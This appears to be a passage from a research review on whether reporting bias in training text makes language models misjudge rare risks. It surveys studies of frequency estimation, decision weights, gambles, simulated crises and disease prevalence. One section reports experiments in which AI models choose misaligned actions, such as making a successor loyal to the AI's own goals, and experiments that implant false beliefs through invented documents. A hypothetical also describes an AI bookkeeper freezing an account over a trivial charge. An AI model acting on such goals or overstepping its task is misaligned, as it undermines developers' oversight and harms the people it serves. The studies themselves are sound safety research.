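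These large improvements suggest that the questions about individuals understated what some models had learned. But the models still fell well short of 46, the score someone would get by knowing only the overall average for each topic and giving it for every group, such as the same rate of diabetes for young and old people. This is a harder standard than uninformed guessing because it requires knowing the true averages.

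Two of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the others on a subset of 63 tasks but also failed to beat the overall average. Plečko and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it again scored zero on all of them. Developers have since released much stronger models, which might find or calculate the right figures more often.

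The direct questions can't show whether models exaggerate remote dangers, because the lowest answer option above zero covered everything up to 5% and was scored as 2.5%. A model that estimated a risk at one in a million would have chosen the same option as one that estimated it at one in 30.

### Learning rates from short stories

Plečko and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the coin test, but with more natural text. They drew 2,500 people from a national survey of drug use, so that the sample reflected the population. They had a model write a short story about each person, giving their age, sex, race and education, and whether they used alcohol, cigarettes, marijuana, cocaine and heroin. One story was about a 22-year-old who worked in a bookshop and had never tried drugs. They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the stories.

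The training produced few improvements on questions about individuals, and all of them were modest. On direct questions, Llama improved on six of the ten simpler tasks and Mistral on three. Both models scored zero on all 33 harder tasks before and after training.

Reporting bias can't explain these results, because every story had to mention whether the person used each drug, whereas ordinary text rarely mentions that, for example, a bookseller has never taken heroin. The models had trouble learning frequencies even from stories that included all the relevant facts.

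The coin test may have gone better because each document contained little besides the coin's name and the result, while drug use was only one of many details in a story. The story experiment also used smaller models than GPT-4, and 2,500 stories include very few examples of each combination of age, race and education. Pre-training uses far more text, so a model might still learn frequencies from it. But the results give some reason to doubt that a model's estimate of the murder rate rises in proportion to the number of murder stories in its training data.

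### How people judge causes of death

People also have to estimate frequencies from an unrepresentative set of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. If newspapers make some deaths easier to remember, people who use this heuristic should overestimate how common those deaths are.

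Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked people to estimate how often Americans died of each of 41 causes. People overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. They also judged some causes too high and others too low compared with equally common causes. Those judged too high included tornadoes, floods and homicide, while those judged too low included asthma, diabetes and stomach cancer.

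The researchers also counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper over a year. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicides were 23% less frequent, so the reporting rate for homicides was about 12 times that for suicides. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer.

Textbooks often use this study to show that the news distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested that conclusion by combining the original data with data from two later studies, one German and one Swiss. He classed each cause of death as dramatic or undramatic, mostly from descriptions in the original study and a companion article (Combs and Slovic, 1979). He then ranked the causes from 0 to 100, separately by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates.

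Relative to undramatic causes of death, dramatic causes ranked about 26 points higher by media coverage than by actual deaths. They ranked only about 3 points higher by people's estimates, and the combined data fitted no difference about seven times better than a difference. The 1978 data showed the supposed bias, but neither later study did.

People's estimates were more closely related to the deaths they could recall among people they knew. Pachur concludes that people may discount examples from the media, even when these come easily to mind. His method compares only the order of the causes, so it could miss some large errors. For example, people might overestimate tornado deaths a hundredfold but still rank tornadoes near the bottom.

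A language model has no friends or relatives whose deaths it can compare with those in the news. But it trains on obituaries and forum posts about family illnesses, and on mortality tables that most people in these studies had probably never read. So it might estimate deaths better than people do, or it might give the news more weight than they seem to.

Nobody appears to have published a version of the 1978 study with language models. The nearest test is probably in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which compares a model's estimates of how likely an outcome is with and without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. This measures the effect of one example in the prompt, whereas inflation by over-reporting would come from thousands of examples in the training text.

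To test whether over-reporting inflates models' estimates, researchers could ask about pairs of causes of death that kill equally many people but get very different amounts of coverage. If a model overestimated rare deaths in general, over-reporting might not be the cause, because uncertain estimates tend to be too high for small numbers and too low for large ones, as people's were in 1978.

### Expectations about everyday quantities

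There is evidence that a model's expectations resemble people's in some areas. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked GPT-4 to predict how long a man of a given age would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked about a man of that age, and repeated the process for 12 rounds. If the model combines each new age with its background expectations (its prior) according to the rules of probability, the starting age gradually stops mattering and the predictions reflect only the prior.

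Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 of these chains for each of several quantities, including film earnings, the lengths of pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. They found that GPT-4's priors broadly resembled those of people. The priors may still be inaccurate, because people can be wrong about how long pharaohs reigned. With only 100 chains, the method would also usually miss an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand.

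### How common a disease is

Medicine has its own reporting bias. Doctors publish case reports about unusual diagnoses because another ordinary case of flu would teach them little. A model that tallied the cases in medical journals would overestimate how common rare diseases are. But medical researchers also publish many figures on disease frequency, so a model has more figures to recall than for most subjects.

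Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots 21 questions about how many Americans have or develop certain diseases. The diseases included two common ones (high blood pressure and diabetes) and two rare ones (laryngeal cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease). The researchers asked each question twice in late 2023 and accepted answers within 10% of the best published figure.

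| Chatbot | Accurate answers, common diseases | Accurate answers, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Google Bard | 63.6% | 35.0% |

All three chatbots did worse on rare diseases, but the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-3.5 also gave no answer to 38% of all questions, which Zhu and colleagues counted as failures, so its poor result on rare diseases may partly reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 documents containing the right figures, its overall accuracy rose from 76.2% to 89.5%.

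The study doesn't settle whether models overestimate how common rare diseases are, because its categories don't separate overestimates from underestimates. It also covered only four diseases, and the chatbots it tested are long out of date.

Doctors often need a different number, the pre-test probability, which is the probability that a patient with particular symptoms has a disease before any test result comes in. A headache, for instance, can be a symptom of a brain tumour, but very few people with headaches have one. Fewer tables cover combinations of symptoms than cover how common each disease is, so a model would probably have to rely more on descriptions of cases. Those descriptions overrepresent unusual diagnoses, which could distort the model's answers more than when it is asked how common a disease is in the whole country.

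### What models mean by "unlikely"

Models often give estimates in words instead of numbers. A traveller who asks about the risk of murder may get the answer "very unlikely" and take it to mean a higher or lower probability than the model's estimate, even if that estimate is right.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

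On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave higher numbers than people for most of the other expressions. They put "possible" at about 51, compared with about 37 for people. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models.

Readers will therefore tend to take a probability word to mean a lower probability than the model assigns to it. If a model describes a side effect as unlikely, a patient may worry less than the model's estimate would justify, and could dismiss the risk even though the model mentioned it and didn't underestimate it.

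Positive and negative words both shifted upwards, though the study's abstract emphasises the shift for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The extra shift for negative words averaged only 2.1 points and was borderline significant, and it was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call this extra shift suggestive. They also note that the human averages come from studies done long before current models existed, so some of the difference could reflect changes in how people use the words.

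The models assessed each expression on its own, but in conversation an expression describes a particular event. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and others, who found that models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. Models might similarly give "unlikely" different numbers for rain and for a plane crash.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent, with an average error of 4.5 points. Answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

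An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a 60% chance of rain, but overestimating a risk of one in 1,000 by that much would turn it into about one in 22. The models may be more accurate near the ends of the scale, but the experiments can't show this because they allowed only whole numbers. One in 300 and one in a million both round to 0, which the prompt defined as an event that will definitely not happen.

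## How models weigh rare outcomes when they choose

A probability estimate alone isn't enough to predict how much a rare outcome will count in a choice. Two shipowners can agree that a voyage has a one in a thousand chance of ending in a wreck, yet only one of them insures the cargo. For people, the weight given to a rare outcome depends a good deal on whether they read the odds or learned them from experience.

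*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of vaccinating a child against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look up the side effects read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor knows these figures too, but has also vaccinated many children and hardly ever seen either side effect, so the doctor and the parents may disagree about the vaccine.

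To test this, they had 100 students in Haifa choose between gambles for small sums of money. Half the students read the payoffs and their odds. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed a payoff drawn at random from that button's gamble. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real. The table gives the share who took the gamble on the left in four of the six problems.

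| Gamble | Alternative | After reading the odds | After clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Students who read the odds were more attracted to rare wins, and more put off by rare losses, than students who clicked. In the first row the rare outcome is winning nothing, and it also mattered more to those who read the odds. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that people overweight rare outcomes described to them and underweight those they learn about from experience. The first half of that conclusion agrees with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks.

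### A sure 3 or a 10% chance of 32

The second row shows how a choice reveals a decision weight. The expected value of the gamble is 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 0 = 3.2, slightly more than the sure 3. Now replace the probability of winning with an unknown weight w. The two options are equally attractive when

w × 32 = 3, so w = 3/32 ≈ 0.094

A person choosing between a 0.1 probability of winning 32 and a sure 3 takes the gamble if they give the win a weight above 0.094, and takes the sure 3 if they give it less. Because 0.094 is so close to the true probability, even slight underweighting is enough to change the choice. A single choice shows only whether the weight is above or below 0.094. To measure the weight, an experimenter can vary the sure amount until the person switches. A switch at 6.4 would mean a weight of 0.2, and a switch at 1.6 a weight of 0.05.

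This calculation assumes the value of money is proportional to its amount. If value grew with the square root of the amount, the choice would flip at a weight of about 0.31, and a person could refuse the gamble without underweighting anything. But that kind of caution should affect both groups of students equally, so it can't explain why 48% of one group took the gamble and only 20% of the other did.

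A simpler explanation is that many of the students who clicked didn't know about the 32. The typical student drew only seven payoffs from that gamble, and 18 of the 25 never saw a win. Of the 19 who saw wins less often than the odds implied, one took the gamble, compared with four of the other six. Choosing the sure 3 after seven zeros in a row is sensible. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. Giving recent draws more weight works against rare outcomes because they are seldom among the last few.

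Researchers have debated how much of the effect remains after accounting for such unlucky samples. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) cite Fox and Hadar's objection that sampling error explains the gap, but argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

### Whether training on text resembles description or experience

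Pre-training text includes tables of vaccine side effects, which put a model in the parents' position. It also includes millions of separate accounts of vaccinations, journeys and parties. Learning from these is closer to the doctor's position, because the model sees outcomes one at a time and most of the accounts don't give the odds.

Unlike the doctor, who sees every child she vaccinates, the model learns only from cases that somebody wrote about. The students in Haifa could have enlarged their small samples by clicking more, but training on more text wouldn't correct for unequal reporting rates.

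So the human results don't predict whether a model trained on text will overweight or underweight a rare event. The experiments on models don't directly answer that question either, because the researchers put the description or the experience into the prompt.

### A hundred rounds of the same choice

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave models and people the same choice 100 times in a row. One option always gave zero points. In the first task, the other option was a gamble that won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. The second task reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10, for an average gain of 0.1. The players weren't told the odds, but after each round they saw the results of both options.

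The study tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, with 40 separate runs for each version of each task. The earlier rounds were only part of the conversation in one version, while every new prompt in the other also listed the full history. The 110 human participants each did one task. In both columns below, a higher figure means the rare outcome had less weight in the choice.

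| | Took the gamble with a rare loss | Refused the gamble with a rare win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 72% |
| Gemini, conversation | 85% | 86% |
| Gemini, full history | 74% | 84% |
| GPT, conversation | 82% | 51% |
| GPT, full history | 90% | 67% |

The models underweighted the rare outcome more than people did in six of the eight comparisons. Bad luck in sampling can't explain this, because the loss of 10 points should occur about ten times in 100 rounds, and the feedback showed it to both models and people even when they had not taken the gamble. After 100 rounds, someone choosing by average payoff would prefer the losing gamble only about 45% of the time, since its average is higher only if the loss has occurred nine times or fewer.

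Horowitz and Plonsky attribute the models' choices to extreme recency. A player who always picks whichever option paid more in the last round will take the first gamble 90% of the time, because it wins 90% of the time. This rule matched 98% of GPT's choices in the first task when GPT had the full history. Averaged over all four tasks in the study, two of which had no rare outcomes, it matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. Right after a loss of 10 points, the models mostly avoided the gamble. One round later, they took it almost as often as if they had not lost.

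People also took the gamble too often, but apparently for a different reason. A rare outcome influenced their choices least when three rounds had passed, and gradually more after that. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people were looking for patterns in a random sequence. Choices that look like the same bias when averaged can therefore come from quite different processes.

In the second task, 92% of GPT's choices matched another simple rule, which was to switch options after any round that didn't pay a positive amount. The safe option paid zero and the gamble usually lost a point, so this rule mostly alternates between them and picks each about half the time. GPT's 51% in that task may therefore not mean that it weighed the rare win better than people did.

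This is evidence of underweighting, but not of dismissal by omission. The rare loss was in the prompt, sometimes several times, but the models gave it little weight because it wasn't recent. Horowitz and Plonsky speculate that next-word prediction itself causes this, since the next word in a conversation usually depends more on the latest remark than on one from fifteen sentences earlier. If so, a model trained on text with no reporting bias might behave the same way.

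### Stated odds and lists of past payoffs

More recent models give less reason to think that extreme recency is inevitable. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 360 people on three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for sure
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

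Each pair also had a version with losses instead of wins. Sometimes the prompt stated the odds, and sometimes it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models read the list and made one choice, whereas in Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks they chose repeatedly and learned from the results.

The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal player who always does so. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. When the options were shown as lists of payoffs, all the leading models matched the ideal player less closely, and the conversational models had by far the largest drop. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an outcome with a 10%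 chance is missing from about one in eight lists of 20 payoffs.

Ge and colleagues then estimated how each model weighed probabilities, using a standard formula from prospect theory:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight, and a γ above 1 gives them too little. With stated odds, γ was 0.79 for people and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which would mean both treat a 10% chance as roughly 14% or 15%. With lists of payoffs, γ rose to 0.92 for people and 0.99 for GPT-5.1. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that GPT-5.1 overweights rare outcomes it reads about, as people do.

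But the figures for the reasoning models don't support that conclusion. The fit for one version of Olmo 3 gave a γ of 1.16 with stated odds, which implies underweighting. The second number in each fit, which describes how the value of money grows with its amount, also differed (0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo). Both fits reproduce the models' choices almost perfectly, because both predict the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs of gambles. A player with no distortion would choose the same options. Three pairs are too few to tell these possibilities apart, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as precise.

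The conversational models chose less consistently. Their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described wins or losses, so a single decision weight describes them poorly. GPT-4.1's fitted γ of 2.17 would shrink a 10% chance to less than 1%, but the formula predicted its choices badly.

Ge and colleagues compared related open models and found that training for mathematical reasoning separated the two groups best. This makes sense, since a model trained that way can easily multiply payoffs by probabilities. But the calculation needs a probability, and when the prompt doesn't give one, a model that weighs a stated 10% as exactly 10% may still badly overestimate the chance of a murder. Its choice will then be wrong by just as much.

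Gamble experiments also can't test whether someone would dismiss a rare outcome simply by failing to think of it. A choice between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 32 mentions the 32, but someone planning a party upstairs has to think unprompted about whether the joists will hold. The smallest probability in either study was also 10%, which isn't very rare. If the formula with GPT-5.1's value of γ held for much smaller risks, a one-in-a-million chance would be weighted as about 14 in a million, but neither study tested risks that small.

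### A recent example in the prompt

Tests of the availability heuristic are more relevant to inflation by over-reporting, because they examine how examples affect judgment. They compare a model's answers with and without a recent example in the prompt.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* applied paired prompts of this kind to 30 biases and 20 models, with 1,000 tests per bias, all about managerial decisions. Its score usually divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one. Answers of 40% and 50%, for example, would score 0.2 if the difference was in the direction of the bias. The recent example had a fairly small effect on GPT-4o, which averaged 0.13 for the availability heuristic, compared with 0.60 for anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number mentioned in the prompt) and 0.48 for framing.

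A newer set of tests, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds little about vivid events. It groups biases into four families, one of which covers information that stands out. The tests for that family check whether a model's preference between two items changes with their order. The preference changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 and 66% for Qwen2.5. That is a serious flaw in a model that judges other people's work, but coming first in a list doesn't make an item vivid in the way a plane crash is. Huang and colleagues mention vivid events only in instructions they added to some prompts, which told the model either to trust or to distrust whatever comes easily to mind.

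Even a large availability score wouldn't show that over-reporting in the training text had inflated a model's estimates. Suppose that training on news had raised a model's estimate of some risk from 1% to 20%. That inflation would be present in the model's answers both with and without the example. The score is the difference between the two answers, so it leaves out the inflation and measures only what the example added. Some of that increase may be reasonable. A manager who hears that a supplier has just gone bankrupt probably should raise her estimate for similar suppliers.

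A better test would use the same odds and the same loss for events that are reported at different rates. A model could buy insurance for a client against a $10,000 loss with a stated chance of one in 1,000. The cause would be a terrorist attack in one prompt and a burst pipe in another, and a fair price would be $10 in both cases. If the model paid more for the first policy, and the extra amount rose with the reporting rate across many causes, over-reporting would be a plausible explanation. Repeating the experiment without the stated odds would show how much of the distortion came from the model's estimates of the odds and how much from the weight it gave them.

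### The same odds in different stories

A model's choices can change with the scenario around a gamble even when the odds are the same. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, invented scenarios with three options each. The options were a certain gain of half a point, a 50% chance of gaining 1 point, and a 25% chance of gaining 2 points, so all three had the same expected value. Each scenario had one version about winning something and one about preventing a loss, and each model answered each version 25 times.

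In a story about a championship match, the models took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when their team was behind and 0.8% of the time when the score was level. This matches prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses. But in a story about changing careers, the models were more cautious when they had something to lose. In a story about a business merger, there was little difference, and no model chose the riskiest option.

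Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical symbols, with no story. Both rated the options equally good every time. He concludes that the bias comes from how the situations are worded, not from the models' ability to calculate. In the military stories, o3 worked out the expected values correctly about 85% of the time, but its choices still tended to shift with the framing.

The championship result may reflect sensible strategy more than bias. The losing team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half point is worthless to it and its coach should gamble. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice. The comparison with the symbolic version is also not quite fair. In its published reasoning, o3 treats the value of a point as constant, which makes indifference the only correct answer, but a point doesn't have a constant value in a match that is nearly lost.

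Payne found no systematic difference between reasoning models and others, while Ge and colleagues found a large one, probably because the studies used different kinds of problems. In Ge's problems, one option had a higher expected value, so a model could choose by calculating it. Payne's options had equal expected values, so even a model that calculated them had to choose on some other basis, which the story provided.

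His experiment tested framing, with no probability below 25%, so it provides no direct evidence on rare events. But the same models appeared reckless in the championship story and timid in the merger, which shows that a decision weight measured in one setting may carry over poorly to another.

### Simulated crises

Payne's military stories are a more natural place to look for probabilities inflated by over-reporting. Historians and journalists write far more about border disputes that became wars than about those that officials quietly settled. If a model learned from that record to expect escalation, it might escalate too readily itself. Based on simulated military crises, Rivera and others warned in 2024 that language models might do this.

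Payne calls that warning overly simplistic. In his English-language scenarios, which covered a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a blocked trade route, models could negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate. They escalated once in 720 valid decisions. Framing did affect their choices. In the border dispute, they matched the other side's move 74.8% of the time when they stood to lose territory and 32.5% when they stood to gain it. In the trade route scenario, they mostly negotiated under both framings.

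These results count against a simple version of inflation, in which a model given a crisis scenario immediately picks the most dramatic option. They don't rule out a slower process, because Payne tested each decision separately. In a long crisis, two models that kept matching each other's moves could reach an outcome neither would have chosen at the start. Payne also excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make the military decisions. Safety training presumably caused these refusals, and it may have made the other models more cautious too.

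In a French version of the border dispute, the models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, compared with none of 240 in English. The difference is too large to be chance alone if the decisions were independent. Payne suggests that French words, or the culture reflected in French training text, make escalation seem a more acceptable policy. But a small change of tone in the translation, or safety training that worked better in English, could also have caused the difference. Payne doesn't compare how often French and English texts describe disputes that escalated, which would be needed to connect the result to reporting bias.

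His own explanation for the low rates in English is that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead the models to act like responsible officials. This also attributes their behaviour to the training text, but to how officials write and talk rather than how often crises end in war. A model could imitate a cautious diplomat while greatly overestimating the chance of war, and the overestimate might even make it more cautious. The choices alone don't show whether a model assigns war a low probability or strongly favours options that avoid it.

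### Treating a routine problem as a crime

Suppose a model keeps a small company's accounts and finds a $40 charge it can't identify. Most such charges are forgotten subscriptions or fees under an unfamiliar name. Say one in 1,000 is fraud, but a fraudulent charge is 500 times as likely to be written about as an innocent one. About a third of the written accounts of unexplained charges would then be about fraud. A model that treated this share as the real risk would put the chance of fraud at about one in three instead of one in 1,000.

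A model's actions would reveal its decision weight, which is how heavily it counts an outcome when choosing. Suppose freezing a company's bank account costs $50 in lost time and saves $2,000 if there is fraud. Freezing it is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 2.5%. If the chance of fraud given a typical unexplained charge is 0.1%, a model that freezes the account over one is giving fraud at least 25 times the weight it deserves.

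But the model might do this even if it doesn't rate fraud as likely. A prompt that introduces a bookkeeper, a company and a mysterious charge looks like the opening of a story, and a writer wouldn't mention the charge if it were only a forgotten subscription. The most probable continuation may therefore be an investigation, even for a model that would state the fraud rate accurately. A military crisis is an even more obvious opening for a story, although the models Payne tested mostly didn't continue it in the most dramatic way.

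These explanations overlap, since reporting bias is part of the reason stories about mysterious charges end in fraud. But they predict different answers to a direct question about the probability of fraud. If the model has learned an inflated fraud rate, its estimate should be high, even when the prompt is a dull spreadsheet with hundreds of ordinary entries. If it is continuing a story, its estimate could be quite accurate, and its actions should become less dramatic as the prompt looks less like fiction. A test would need to record both the estimate and the action in the same situation, because the action alone shows only a high decision weight.

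## What changes the frequencies a model learns

A model may overestimate the murder rate because its training text contains many murder stories, because uncertain estimates of small numbers tend to be too high on any subject, or because later training made its answers more cautious. The best way to test the effect of the text is to change it and keep everything else the same. If text frequency affects the model's estimates, they should change too, and the size of the change measures how much the text matters.

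### More text of the same kind

More text from the same sources has the same skew, but a larger model might still make better use of indirect clues, as larger models did with banana colours. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scale helps with other things people leave out, using models that learn from pictures and their captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a crowd may write "at the game today!" but won't count the people. People also seldom mention in captions where objects are relative to each other, what is absent, or what happened before or after.

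Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the Web, for words that express spatial relations, negation, time and counting. Spatial words turned up in 0.3% of captions, but some were in phrases such as "right of way". After checking 100 examples by hand, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions involve spatial reasoning about the picture. Their estimates were 0.1% for negation, 0.2% for time and 1.7% for counting, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions.

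The researchers then compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The versions differed in size, number of training captions (from 80 million to two billion) and length of training. Increasing the scale didn't improve spatial or temporal reasoning, and it barely helped with negation, where the error stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages made one version worse at all of these tasks except negation, where it still scored below chance.

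Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. One set of instructions, from the older COCO collection, told annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. Only 2% of the resulting captions involved time, and 2% involved negation. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those figures rose to 44% and 52%. Asking for one kind didn't elicit the others, so whoever writes the instructions has to know what is missing.

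The researchers tested whether such captions would help a model by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, on about 26,000 examples. The model counted correctly 49.8% of the time before fine-tuning, 50.7% after fine-tuning with counting in 6.9% of the examples, and 54.4% after fine-tuning on the same number of examples with counting in 39% of them. Changing the mix therefore raised the score by 3.7 percentage points, or about 19 more correct answers on a test of 507 images.

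These results concern skills rather than frequencies, and several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on the spatial test, though their developers don't disclose the training data. Still, the results suggest that more text from the same writers may not supply what those writers leave out, so scale alone may not teach a model about overloaded floors.

### Changing how much text covers one subject

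Developers can also raise or lower the share of text on a single subject. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with text about AI systems, which often misbehave in fiction and in writing about AI safety. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

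The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and gave it a choice between a good and a bad action. In one situation, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Only some of the questions had matching invented documents.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, matching documents | Bad action chosen, no matching documents |
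|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

This is strong evidence that a small change in the text can change what a model does. But the same amount of added text moved the choices by 6 points in one direction and 36 in the other, so the effect per document isn't constant.

Part of the effect also survived supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text with added good behaviour chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text with added bad behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

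The experiment measured models' choices, not their estimates of how often AI systems misbehave. A model's prediction of what an AI assistant would do is close to an expectation, but a model could choose the good action every time and still greatly overestimate the rate of misbehavior.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring belief. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that supported a false claim. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the actual 350°F. They then asked questions that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its equipment. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it.

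Models usually came to believe claims that could conceivably be true, and kept believing them when challenged. Their belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge was more fragile. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

So new text can change a model's numerical estimates, even several steps away from the claim. But the documents asserted the claim, so a model could learn it the way it would learn a published murder rate. Reporting bias can occur even when every murder story in a newspaper is true. The experiment doesn't show whether 40,000 true murder stories would raise a model's estimate of the murder rate.

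Slocum and colleagues put a marker at the start of each invented document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model tended to mention the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. Over-reporting a subject in training data can therefore make a model bring it up too often, which is a different problem from overestimating how common it is.

Text frequency doesn't always decide which claim a model adopts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In the training text, each problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so copying the frequencies would favour neither. The paper suggests that random errors are harder to learn because a model can't predict them from the problem. Coherent errors would not have this disadvantage.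 Reporting bias is probably a coherent error, because newspapers everywhere prefer covering murders to covering heart disease, so a model is unlikely to discard it as noise.

*Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) may be the experiment closest to everyday reporting bias. The researchers adapted BERT to a week of news about the coronavirus or a month of economic news from particular outlets, then gave it questions from opinion surveys. They compared its answers with the public's rather than with real frequencies.

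Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adding true stories about a rare event to the training text, without changing the statistics in it, affects a model's estimate of how often the event happens. The coin test came close, but its training text had no reporting bias.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

If developers knew the reporting rates, they could undo the bias by dividing each event's share of the text by its rate. With q(e) as the text share of event e and r(e) as its reporting rate:

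world share of e = [q(e) / r(e)] / Σ [q(e′) / r(e′)]

Suppose that local websites and newspapers mention three kinds of household accident, with these invented figures:

| Accident | Text share | Mentions per accident | Text share ÷ rate | World share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen burn | 8% | 0.1 | 80 | 80% |
| Fall from a ladder | 2% | 0.2 | 10 | 10% |
| House fire | 90% | 9 | 10 | 10% |

Fires and falls are equally common in the result, although the text mentions fires 45 times as often. The result gives only the share of accidents that each of the three types makes up. Converting these shares into accidents per household requires the real frequency of at least one type.

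The rates are hard to find because calculating them means dividing mentions by real occurrences, which requires already knowing how often the event happens. The correction is therefore useful only if a rate measured in one place or period also holds in another. Isch's finding that coverage hardly follows deaths suggests this is unlikely. Errors in the rates also distort the corrected frequencies. If each fire really produced three mentions instead of nine, the actual share of fires in the world would be 25%, not 10%.

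Reporting rates also depend on the mix of genres. Suppose eight of the nine mentions of each fire come from newspapers, while burns and falls appear only on other websites. If a developer removes the newspapers but keeps dividing by nine to correct for inflation, the corrected share of fires falls to about 1%, which is an underestimate.

Dividing an event's number of mentions by its reporting rate might reduce the inflation caused by over-reporting. But it can't recover an event or a danger that nobody mentions, because zero divided by any rate is still zero.

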